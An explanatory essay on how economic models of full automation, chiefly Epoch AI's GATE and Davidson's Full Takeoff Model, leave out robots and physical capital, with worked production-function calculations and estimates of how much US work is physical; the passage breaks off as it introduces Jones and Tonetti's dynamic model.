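# Physical Capital, Robots and Manual Work in AI Models of Full Automation

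## What full automation requires beyond intelligence

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every task that people do for pay, including physical tasks. Economists and AI researchers have built models that estimate when it will arrive and how fast output will grow before and after. Most of these models assume that computing power alone is enough to automate a task. That is a fair simplification for drafting a contract but not for laying bricks, because somebody first has to build a machine that can lay them, and then build enough of these machines, along with the factories and power lines needed to make and power them.

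Such a model usually describes a loop. Investors buy chips and data centers. Developers use the computation to train more capable AI systems and to run more copies of them. The systems take over tasks from people, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for the next round of chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, published one such model, GATE. According to its documentation, the central assumption is that AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. Modelers multiply the two and call the product effective compute. Epoch AI asks readers to treat the results as conditional forecasts and to trust the broad pattern more than the numbers.

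More compute does buy more AI. Whether more AI buys more output depends on what else production needs.

### Unlimited architects, ten bricklayers

Growth economists have lately taken to treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks, as Tritsaris (2025) notes in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*. A task is one piece of paid work. Drawing a floor plan is a cognitive task, since an architect could do it entirely through a computer. Laying bricks is a physical task, since it requires moving and handling things. Take a building site with ten architects and ten bricklayers that finishes one house a month. (No real site has that many architects, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

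A production function is the rule that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common choice is this one:

Y = A [α R^ρ + (1 − α) N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, R is the amount of cognitive work, N is the amount of physical work, A is technology, and α is the weight of cognitive work in production. The parameter ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. When σ is above one, plenty of one input largely makes up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below one, the scarce input limits output.

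Suppose AI supplies a hundred times as many architects, the number of bricklayers stays at ten, and each kind of work has a weight of one half. With an elasticity of 2, the site finishes about thirty houses a month. With an elasticity of 1, it finishes ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, it finishes 1.98, and even a million times as many architects would not raise output above two. In this last case, bricklaying is a bottleneck task, which means it limits total output however much of the other work gets done. The architects' share of the site's income also falls from half to about one percent.

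An industry's share of the economy can shrink or grow after machines take over much of its work. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI on automating remote work, cites farming, which shrank to 1–2% of US output after machines largely took it over. Powered looms and spinning machines transformed British textiles just as thoroughly during the Industrial Revolution, but that industry's share of the economy grew.

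The site also uses a crane, mixers and scaffolding. If the owners of that equipment receive $35 of every $100 the site earns and workers receive the other $65, the site's capital share is 35%. The share rises as machines take over tasks, because income that was paid as wages now goes to the machines' owners.

An accumulable factor is an input that investment can increase, such as cranes. One building site can hire bricklayers away from another, but a country cannot manufacture more of them. If robots can lay bricks, investment can expand bricklaying too. Doubling the software, robots and cranes together then doubles output (economists call this constant returns to scale), and some of the extra output can be invested in the next doubling. Much of the case for explosive growth after full automation rests on this feedback. The speed of that growth depends on the robot doubling time, which is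 how long the capacity to do physical work takes to double. A fast doubling time for chips does not make up for a slow one for robots.

### Four dates that forecasts run together

A single forecast date for the automation of all work can stand for any of four events:

- AI can do every cognitive task.
- Robots can do every physical task.
- Enough robots, tools, buildings and power exist for machines to do the work.
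- Economic growth accelerates.

Full automation arrives once AI and robots together can do every task, even if most of the robots have not yet been deployed.

Chips, data centers and the electricity to run them limit how soon AI can do every cognitive task. Automation models that start from compute already account for much of this limit. AI is still used for much less than it could do, even among tasks that need no physical body. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in 2026 that language models could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covered only 33% of them.

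For robots, the physical limits are in the machine itself. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a McKinsey Global Institute study, lists dexterity, mobility, safety around people and battery life among the obstacles for humanoids. A larger data center can train a better controller for a robot hand, but someone still has to design a capable hand.

Full automation also requires enough robots. Suppose the first ten thousand robots that can do any physical job have been built, and the economy needs ten million. The number of robots must double about ten times, which takes a decade at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one a quarter. The pace depends on factory capacity, materials, power supply and other non-compute capital (produced equipment other than AI chips and data centers). Expanding any of these quickly also costs more per unit, and economists call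 the extra expense an adjustment cost. A model omits this delay if it assumes that robots do all physical work as soon as they are capable of it.

Growth could accelerate before or after robots take over physical work. Barnett estimated the effect of AI automating only remote work, which he took to be 34% of all work. He assumed that digital workers would expand the remote workforce 100 to 1,000 times (a digital worker is the amount of computation that does as much of a task as one human worker), and that about half of the displaced people would move into jobs that need their physical presence. US output grows more than tenfold if the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is 10, and roughly doubles if it is 0.5. Even the doubling, spread over a decade, would mean growth of about 7% a year without any robots.

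That doubling follows from the formula. At 0.5, unlimited remote work lifts output to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level. Moving half of the displaced workers into non-remote jobs raises the supply of non-remote labor by about a quarter. Together, the two changes multiply output by 1.9. After that, more digital workers add nothing, and growth falls back unless the economy can also expand its physical inputs. So a forecast of fast growth before robots may be right only for an initial burst of some years.

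Barnett thinks an elasticity of 0.5 is far too pessimistic. He borrowed the figure from studies of how poorly other goods replace food. As evidence for a higher one, he cites 2020, when roughly a third of US workers began working from home and real output fell by only about 9%. He also cites a review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labor, most of them between 1 and 3 and perhaps nearer 4 after a correction for publication bias. The pandemic evidence seems weak. Moving an accountant's desk to her kitchen does not change how much accounting the economy has for each bricklayer, and the bricklayers who kept their jobs still went to the site. Barnett allows that the small loss of output may only show that many tasks could have been done remotely all along, though he thinks automating them would have enormous effects in that case too. The estimates for skilled labor are more relevant,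 but the ratio of skilled to unskilled work has never risen a hundredfold in any economy, so they provide little evidence about elasticity that far out.

### How much work is physical

The usual starting point for estimating the physical share of the economy is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), a paper from the first months of the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman went through nearly 1,000 US occupations in O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. They ruled out working from home if survey answers for an occupation met any of fifteen conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day or operating vehicles being very important to the job. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. The remaining 63% of jobs and 54% of wages are often used as the physical share.

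The 37% of jobs classed as able to be done from home is a poor measure of how much work is non-physical. A single disqualifying answer classes all of a job's hours as non-remote, including paperwork. Working directly with the public also disqualifies a job, and this was the most common reason among occupations that failed on only one condition (14% of employment). The method also errs in the other direction by classing 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which the paper describes as sensible at a time when many schools were teaching remotely. Reclassifying teachers as non-remote would lower the 37% by about six percentage points.

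Barnett looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. He had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and it labeled 34% as remote. The similarity to the 2020 figure of 37% of jobs is a coincidence, since all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. Barnett attributes the difference to the purposes of the two studies. The 2020 study was about what work a country could get by with doing from home, so remote medical appointments and lessons counted. Barnett wanted to know what work software in control of a computer might soon take over.

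A count of tasks also gives a task that fills the day the same weight as one that comes up twice a year. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) shows how this affects measures of exposure to AI, and the same problem applies to measures of physical work. For forest and conservation workers, 29% of tasks count as highly exposed to AI, but those tasks take up only about 4% of working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks count as highly exposed, and those tasks take up 89% of working time.

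Hours are therefore the better unit, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) estimate shares of labor time in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*. They split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller activities, had three language models classify each by its physical demands, and weighted the results by employment and estimated time. Purely digital activities take up 48.9% of US labor time. Another 14.8% requires sensing or moving through a physical place without handling anything. Handling objects takes the remaining 36.3%: 16.2% in settings that engineers can arrange in advance, such as a workstation, 19.5% in unpredictable settings, and 0.6% under real-time pressure. (The paper's text gives 31.6% for handling, which does not match its table.) Repeated runs on a sample of tasks agreed on the physical level only about 89% of the time, so these shares are less precise than the decimals suggest.

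The same table crosses physical difficulty with mental difficulty. About four fifths of the handling time goes to tasks that are self-evident or follow a procedure that someone could write down in full. Smarter AI would not obviously help much with these tasks, which lack a machine that can carry them out.

Yee and colleagues use a different method and reach nearly the same total. They estimate that physical work accounts for about 35% of US hours, and for more than half the hours of about 40% of workers. Because the two estimates are so close, a figure of 35 or 36% for handling and similar work is fairly believable. The share is higher if every task that requires being near things or people counts as physical. Adding the sensing and moving raises it to 51%, and this broader definition would also include some care and teaching that Yee and colleagues class as nonphysical, since that work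 draws on social skills that often require a person in the room.

Non-remote jobs also include cognitive work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use the example of a technician who diagnoses and repairs heating systems. The diagnosis requires only judgment, while the repair is mostly manual work in a cramped and unfamiliar space. AI could take over the diagnosis years before any robot can do the repair. One of the two fixed the plumbing at home using photographs and Claude's advice instead of calling a plumber. This illustrates how cognitive work can leave a manual trade, but a person still did the manual work, unpaid.

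In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas objects that the standard method of adding up shares assumes tasks are separable, so that automating one has no effect on the productivity of the others. He thinks this is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. A heating technician with instant diagnoses might fit in more repairs a day or might spend the saved minutes driving, and we can't tell which from the shares alone.

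Physical work makes up a smaller share of wages than of hours, because it tends to pay less. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) scores 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what robots are meant to do. Exposure was highest in construction, farming, transportation and production, and it fell as wages and required education rose. The paper presents the scores as a ranking and an upper bound, because they leave out whether a suitable robot is ready, what it costs and whether anyone would install it.

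No good published figure exists for the share of wages that people earn by handling things, but Dingel and Neiman's numbers allow a rough estimate. They found that non-remote jobs pay about 30% less than remote ones. If the same gap holds between physical and other hours, the 36% of hours spent on handling earns about 28% of wages. The gap may well not hold within a single job (a surgeon's best-paid hours are manual), so the estimate could be off by several percentage points. These figures are also only for the United States. When Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, they found that those with less than a third of US income per person may have only half as many jobs that people can do from home. A forecast for the world economy should therefore assume more physical work than any of the US figures.

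The physical share of work matters a good deal in a growth model. In a column for CEPR, an economic policy research network, Dingel and Neiman warned against reading a share of jobs as a share of output, because remote and non-remote jobs probably depend on one another. In the production function, that dependence limits output. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs, unlimited cognitive work can multiply output by at most one divided by physical work's share of income. The limit is 1.9 times today's output if that share is 54%, and 3.6 times if it is 28%.

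## How two timeline models treat machines and physical tasks

Those limits hold only while people still do the physical work, so a forecast of full automation also needs a date when machines take that work over. Two models, GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, derive their dates from computing power, and each puts full automation roughly two decades after the model's publication. Full automation in GATE means that AI does every paid task, including bricklaying, but it covers only cognitive tasks in the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

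### Digital bricklayers

In *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues imagine a planner who runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital, aiming for the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner also splits the available computation between training better AI systems and running existing ones. Output follows this production function:

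Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

Y is output, A is technology, K is non-compute capital, and F is any input in fixed supply, such as land. T is the task composite, a single number for how much work people and AI systems get done across all tasks. By default, the exponent on K (α) is 0.35 and the exponent on F (μ) is zero, so F drops out and output depends on T^0.65 and K^0.35. If the composite grows tenfold while capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5.

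The composite combines the individual tasks in much the same way as the building-site formula combined architects and bricklayers:

T = (∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here T_i is the amount of task i that gets done, with tasks ordered from 0 (easiest for AI) to 1 (hardest). The default for ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much the composite can rise. If a third of the tasks had unlimited labor and nobody changed jobs, it would rise only 1.9-fold. The default comes from economy-wide elasticity estimates (0.45 to 0.87), which may differ from the elasticity between tasks.

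How many tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute that went into the largest training run, with some allowance for letting a system run longer on a hard problem. Modelers count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Below some level C₀, AI can do only an initial share f₀ of tasks. Above a higher level C₁, it can do all of them. In between, the share f rises with the logarithm of effective compute C:

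f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

The default initial share is 10%. C₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP, and C₀ is about six orders of magnitude lower, near 10^30.5. The largest training run at the model's start in 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Once automation begins, each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks. Bricklaying is at some point on this line, and AI can do it as soon as effective compute passes that point.

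The last step turns computation into workers:

N_i = C_i / R_i

C_i is the computation that the planner spends each year on running AI for task i, and R_i is the yearly computation needed to do as much of the task as one person. The number of digital workers is N_i = C_i/R_i. By default, R_i rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The low figure is based on software that recognizes printed characters, and the high one on an estimate of the human brain's computation, which the modelers raised by an order of magnitude or two because the brain is so efficient.

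Under these defaults, one digital bricklayer needs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a year if bricklaying is halfway along the line and training has already passed its threshold. At the model's starting prices, the chips for that cost about $30. If bricklaying is the hardest task of all, the chips cost $1 million. The price falls as chips and algorithms improve. The chips are the only cost of adding the worker. For any task that AI can do, the amount of work is human workers plus digital workers, T_i = L_i + N_i, with no term for equipment such as a robot arm or a trowel.

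The arm and the trowel are part of K, but K is a single undifferentiated stock of all the world's physical capital apart from compute, and it raises the output of every task alike. The planner can buy more of it but can't direct any of it to bricklaying. The date when AI can first lay bricks also doesn't depend on what K consists of. With the same effective compute, an economy whose capital was all office towers would automate bricklaying on the same day as one full of robot factories.

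Erdil and colleagues call the distinction between cognitive and manual tasks "likely to be particularly consequential", because AI has made slower progress in the physical world and because digital workers there may need a different production function. They left it out of their model because including it would have required a lot of computation. It would also have been highly speculative, since nobody had good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or of the parameters that govern production with robots.

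Adding a stock of robots would require more computation. The solver already optimizes five decisions for each year over a horizon of about 160 years, and robots would add at least one more decision and a second scale of task difficulty. Measuring the amount of physical work has become easier since 2025, because Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimates of labor time now give a usable figure, at least for the United States. The parameters for robots are still much harder to find.

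Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, acknowledges that the model lets disembodied AI perfectly replace human labor in all tasks, although in practice AI would probably need equipment such as robots. It also describes as unrealistic that, with the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to developing AI. By the model's own estimate, actual spending on compute at the start is $200 billion a year.

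The planner's heavy spending makes sense if chips alone will soon do all the world's work. The model's omission of robots is probably not the only cause of that spending, since the planner, unlike any company, also foresees the future perfectly and counts every benefit of research to society. But the model's two headline results both depend on the assumption that chips alone can do the work. The first is that the world can amass enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The second is that growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

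GATE has an optional setting that comes close to representing a physical limit. A user can make the planner uncertain about how far automation will go by adding curves that level off at, say, 65% of tasks. But the true curve always reaches 100%, and the planner gradually learns this. A user can therefore model investors who fear that computation won't be enough for physical work, but can't model a world where it isn't enough. Epoch AI's documentation lists two other add-ons, for labor reallocation and for the wider benefits of research, and neither adds machines. Raising C₁ would delay full automation, but only by requiring more computation.

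### How fast capital can grow in GATE

GATE does limit how fast the planner can build things, through an adjustment cost on ordinary capital:

I_K = I_k + a_K I_k² / (2K)

The planner spends I_K and gets new capital worth I_k. The parameter a_K, one year by default, is roughly the time in which the capital stock could double without serious extra cost. Wear and aging remove 6.5% of the stock each year.

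Suppose the planner halts all consumption and invests all of initial world output, $110 trillion, in the initial capital stock of $450 trillion. Let x be new capital as a fraction of the existing stock. Then x + x²/2 = 110/450 = 0.244, which gives x = 0.220. After depreciation, capital grows by 15.5% in a year. Even with no consumption, the stock would take almost five years to double at that rate.

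If the task composite grows tenfold while capital is still $450 trillion, output rises about 4.5-fold, to $491 trillion. The same rule gives x + x²/2 = 1.092 and x = 0.784, so capital can grow by about 72% a year. This is again an upper limit, because it leaves no output for consumption or chips.

A tenfold rise in the composite is not an extreme case in this model. It happens when unlimited digital workers do about 60% of tasks and everyone who did those tasks moves to the other 40%. The default setting allows this move immediately, so an architect can become a bricklayer overnight. (The alternative setting is that nobody ever changes tasks, which is just as unrealistic in the other direction.)

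GATE's weak point is the order of events. In the model, more computation raises the composite, which raises output, and the extra output pays for more capital. But if some of the newly automated tasks are physical, the robots for them have to exist before those tasks can add to output.

The growth limit also depends on the adjustment parameter and how much people save. The table shows the limit for some alternative values, calculated from the formula above with the other defaults unchanged.

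| Share of output invested in capital | a_K | Capital growth at the start | Capital growth after the composite rises tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 year | 15.5% | 72% |
| 100% | 2 years | 13.8% | 59% |
| 100% | 10 years | 7.8% | 31% |
| 27% | 1 year | about 0% | 20% |

The 27% is the world's actual savings rate. It barely maintains the capital stock because Erdil and colleagues estimated the stock by dividing annual savings by a depreciation rate of about 6%. The settings for a_K range from half a year to two years. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates of about 1 to 3 from British data for 1970–2000, and other work with values from roughly 0.1 to 10. Britain's capital stock never grew at close to 72% a year then, so the British estimates provide little evidence about adjustment costs at such speeds.

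The paper's list of parameters also contains what looks like an error. It says that investing an amount equal to the existing capital stock in one year would lose around 70% to adjustment costs. But with a_K at one year, the equation gives a loss of 27%, so about 73% of the money becomes capital. Anyone who relies on the example will greatly overestimate how much GATE restrains capital growth.

At the default settings, adding as much computing capacity in one year as already exists costs ten times the normal price, while adding as much ordinary capital as already exists costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The modelers justify the difference by the difficulty of expanding the chip supply chain, and cite a study in which chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. That seems fair for chips, but if robots count as ordinary capital, the model makes them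 as easy to mass-produce as warehouses are to build.

It is easier still because the rule compares new investment with the entire capital stock. In the earlier example, the economy has ten thousand capable robots and needs ten million. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, ten million robots cost $500 billion, about 0.1% of the world's capital. If the planner bought them all in one year, on top of ordinary investment, the rule would add only about 6% to their price. A real manufacturer would have to expand production enormously to fill the order, but the calculation does not include the number of existing robot factories.

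Slow capital growth also limits output only weakly. The production function has an elasticity of one between capital and the task composite, so more work can always make up for a shortage of machines and buildings. If the composite doubled every year and the planner added no capital, output would still grow by 57% a year. Before full automation, the tasks that AI can't do keep the composite from growing that fast. Afterwards, only the supply of computation limits it, even for physical tasks such as unloading ships.

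### A threshold based on the brain

The date of full automation in GATE depends heavily on C₁, the amount of computation at which AI can do every task, which is set at 10^36.5 FLOP. Erdil and colleagues took this figure from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Her method, known as biological anchors, starts from quantities such as the computation that a human brain performs or that evolution used to produce it. The figure is very uncertain, and the model accepts values from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP.

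A brain-based figure is relevant to physical work because the brain controls the hands, and a system with as much computing power as a brain might control a robot's hands about as well if it had the right training. But Cotra's estimate applies at best to the controller. It doesn't cover whether anyone can build a durable robot hand, or how many such hands factories could produce. The date when GATE reaches 100% is therefore the date when AI could direct all the work in the economy, and full automation could come later.

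Training the controller might also take longer than its computing requirements alone would imply. GATE does not model data, and the paper acknowledges that this could make its timelines too optimistic. It singles out tasks that depend on a physical body or on experiments, where data can be especially expensive to collect. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of what a bricklayer's hands feel.

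GATE also omits most technical progress, which probably biases its growth estimates downward. It holds the technology term A constant, so only chips and AI algorithms improve. Medicine and robot design don't, and AI can't speed up research in these fields, although many economists expect much of AI's effect on growth to come from such research. Erdil and colleagues say the model may therefore be too conservative about growth. They held A constant for simplicity, and because letting AI improve technology in general can make growth rates rise without limit, which their solution method can't easily handle.

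GATE leaves out robots, which makes physical tasks too easy to automate and moves full automation earlier. It also leaves out general technical progress, which mostly makes the economy grow too slowly, although a richer economy could also buy more chips and so reach the threshold sooner. These biases don't simply cancel, so a GATE forecast could have roughly the right growth rate in some year and still be far off on when machines can do everything.

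### The Full Takeoff Model and the plumber's brain

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks more narrowly how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. He calls this interval takeoff, and he calls AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI).

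The full *Takeoff speeds report* defines cognitive tasks more broadly than work done through a computer. The definition covers any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second which movements to make, but not the movements themselves. AGI in this sense could steer a robot plumber if somebody had built one. Its arrival would therefore remove one obstacle to automating physical tasks, but developing the robot's hands and batteries and the factories to produce it would remain obstacles.

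Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. This is hard to apply to manual trades, because a plumber's wage pays for both cognitive and physical work. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, assuming that world GDP is $100 trillion and labor receives about half of it. He says in a note that this estimate is a bit high, since many tasks include some physical labor.

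By his definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and organizations could do it within a year. For AI to readily automate the task, he also requires enough computation to run a copy for every worker it would replace. He sets no matching requirement for machine bodies, which is consistent with a target that leaves out physical tasks.

Davidson guesses that AGI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version of the calculation without any help from AI, the effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raises that to about twelve years. Letting AI automate part of the research and part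 of the wider economy lowers it to about five. When he runs the model many times with different inputs, the median is about three years.

The same runs give a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than in Cotra's original framework. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website gives a median date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. The difference is small compared with the spread in Davidson's 2023 runs, where the middle 80% of takeoffs lasted from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

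The Full Takeoff Model and GATE are not independent sources for these dates. Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the computation needed to train AGI, which has a median of about 10^36 FLOP, and GATE's default is 10^36.5. The Full Takeoff Model treats this amount as enough for all cognitive tasks, while GATE treats it as enough for all tasks, including physical ones. Both readings can be right only if physical tasks need almost nothing beyond cognition. Davidson's reading is much closer to what the brain-based estimate measures.

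### Capital in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each uses capital, labor and effective compute, along with levels of automation and general technology. The results of each time step determine how much capital and computation are available in the next. Population and general technology follow paths set outside the model, so technology outside AI can improve, unlike in GATE.

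None of the functions has a separate input for robots. But capital matters far more than in GATE because the elasticity of substitution is below one, so machines and buildings can become a bottleneck. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that GDP would rise only about fourfold if cognitive labor became infinite while capital and technology stayed fixed. In GATE, a tenfold increase in the task composite is enough to raise output 4.5-fold with the same capital.

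The building-site formula produces such a ceiling with capital in place of the bricklayers. Suppose capital and labor each receive half of income at the start and ρ is −0.5, which is an elasticity of two thirds. The ceiling is then (1/2)^(1/ρ), or four times the starting output. Davidson's own functions are more elaborate, so these values are only illustrative. In the simple formula, output is proportional to capital once cognitive labor is abundant, so it can double only as fast as capital and technology allow. Davidson therefore thinks that an increase from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

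Davidson chose parameters that make physical infrastructure a much tighter bottleneck on GDP than on research. He had no direct estimate, so he used a thought experiment. He imagined copying the smartest human minds into computers and running billions of them at a hundred times normal speed. It seemed to him that they could speed up research and development a great deal, but that they could not raise GDP by nearly as much if they tried to provide people with goods and services using only existing technology.

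The part about goods is persuasive, for the same reason that unlimited architects add little to a building site. I'm less sure about research, because software research needs computation for its experiments, and hardware research needs laboratories and trial runs in chip factories. Davidson includes capital in both, but with a weaker bottleneck. If experiments hold research back more than he assumes, AGI itself arrives later.

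A shortage of houses or robots, by contrast, would have little effect on his AGI date of 2043. In the model, automation mainly speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which then makes the next training run larger. The wider economy mostly supplies money. If physical bottlenecks kept GDP from rising, investors would have less to spend on training, but AI would continue to improve AI. A shortage of robots could still delay full automation, which is not what the 2043 date refers to.

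Limits on chips and electricity are a bigger problem for Davidson's model. It does not model energy, silicon or semiconductor factories separately, and their costs enter only through trends in how much computation a dollar buys. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that strong demand could push chip prices back up, and that chip supply would then limit how many AI systems anyone can run. GATE is stricter, with its tenfold price for doubling computing capacity in a year.

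Davidson also separates the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their impact, and considers his framework most reliable for capabilities. Regulation or scarce equipment could make impact lag well behind, and his measures of impact leave out various possible delays. Much like GATE's default, the model also moves displaced workers to other tasks immediately, so it overstates how productive automation would be in the short run.

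He measures impact by how quickly world output doubles. In his illustration, output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1. His best guess is similar, with the doubling time shrinking by a factor of three or four a couple of times, then by slightly less than two at each later step.

A one-year doubling of output is hard to reconcile with the fourfold ceiling. Near the ceiling, more AI adds almost nothing, so within a year the economy would need twice as much capital, technology that makes the same capital twice as productive, or some mixture of the two. The fastest doubling of world output in the historical series that Davidson uses took 15 years, from 1962 to 1977.

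## Growth models that separate physical from cognitive tasks

Doubling world output in one year looks even harder if people still have to do the physical work. GATE can't simulate this case, but its production function is simple enough to calculate the result by hand.

### How far output can rise

Suppose half of all tasks are physical. That is close to the broader estimate from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's figures, 51% of US labor time. Workers start out spread evenly over all tasks, and every quantity starts at one. The task composite is then

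T = (½ C^ρ + ½ P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is the amount of work on each cognitive task, P is the amount on each physical task, and ρ is GATE's default of −0.65.

Now let AI supply unlimited cognitive work. Because ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks as C grows. It is 0.22 when C is 10, 0.05 when C is 100, and zero in the limit. The cognitive half of the formula disappears and leaves

T = (½)^(1/ρ) × P = 2.9 × P

P depends on what displaced workers do. If they stay out of physical work, P is still 1 and T is 2.9. If they all move into it, every physical task has twice as many workers, so P is 2 and T is 5.8.

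Output in GATE is Y = T^0.65 × K^0.35. With capital fixed, output rises to 2.0 times its old level (2.9^0.65) if displaced workers stay out, and to 3.1 times (5.8^0.65) if they all move. If capital instead grows in proportion to output, K equals Y and the formula simplifies to Y = T, so the ceilings become 2.9 and 5.8 times the old level.

The same steps work for other physical shares. In the table, 36% is the share of US labor time spent handling things, and 63% is the share of US jobs that people can't do entirely from home.

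| Physical share of tasks | Capital fixed, displaced workers stay out | Capital fixed, all move | Capital grows with output, displaced workers stay out | Capital grows with output, all move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36% | 2.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 63% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The figures in the right-hand column would take a long time to reach. Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) cites official figures showing that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. At that rate, capital would take about 53 years to grow 5.8-fold. That is an overestimate, because investment would surely rise if the new bricklayers lacked mixers and scaffolding, but capital would still take far longer to catch up than a data center takes to build. The table also holds technology constant, and better tools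 would raise every figure in it.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, built a model around this ceiling. Their economy has a physical sector, which combines workers with ordinary capital to produce P, and an intelligence sector, which combines workers with AI to produce I. They count work as physical if someone has to be there in person, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. P and I combine into total output by the same formula as physical and cognitive work on the building site, with a weight of τ on the physical sector. As I grows without limit, output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, which they call intelligence saturation. In an interview with Penn Engineering for *How might AI shape the future of work*, Kording gave the example of restacking books on a table, which takes a certain amount of time. A better plan may save a few steps, but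 someone still has to lift each book.

Kording and Marinescu use a baseline elasticity of 0.6, almost the same as GATE's. The agreement is little evidence that the figure is right, because nobody has measured how well intelligence can replace physical work across an economy. Kording and Marinescu borrowed the figure from studies of capital and labor in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labor resembles the intelligent one.

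The baseline τ of 0.20 is even less certain, because they picked it to illustrate a particular path of wages. If P, I and Y all start at one, it puts the ceiling at 11 times the starting output, before any workers move. They also try 0.35, which lowers the ceiling to 4.8 times the starting output, and 0.10, which raises it to 32 times. Their own data suggest a higher value than the baseline, since manual occupations account for 30% of US earnings and 44% of employment. A τ of 0.30 would lower the ceiling to about 6 times.

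In the model, workers displaced from intelligence tasks by AI crowd into the physical sector. Wages rise at first because abundant intelligence makes each physical worker more productive. In the baseline, wages later fall as more and more people share the same trucks and tools. If AI capital also doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. Doubling physical capital in the simulation raises the peak wage and makes the early increase steeper. The table columns in which everyone moves assume that people will take physical jobs at any wage, which becomes less likely as wages fall.

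As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu point out that computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at their height in the 1990s and 2000s, even though the price of computation collapsed. That fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that those computers could do very few of the tasks people did. Their evidence from gifted people is weaker. Children with an IQ above 140 did reasonably well in life, but not all of them were spectacularly successful. Each of them had only one body and 24 hours in a day, so we can infer little from them about a million copies of a capable system.

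### Weak links

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who often raises the same puzzle about computers. He notes that the computer on your desk is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to weak links, another name for bottleneck tasks. For example, the failure of a single seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, regardless of how sound the rest of it was.

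In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti derive the ceiling in a more general form. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With s at one half and GATE's elasticity of about 0.61, this gives 2.9, which matches the earlier result for the case where capital grows and workers do not move.

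Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links limit output much more. They also assume that cognitive labor earns a third of GDP, half of labor's two-thirds share. Under these assumptions, infinite productivity in every cognitive task raises GDP by about 18%. Most of the difference from GATE comes from the elasticity. With GATE's elasticity and the same third of GDP, output would rise by 87%.

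Their main model is dynamic. Machines and people can each do any task, with a productivity that varies by task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Part of output pays for research, which improves the machines, which then take over more tasks in production and in research itself. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

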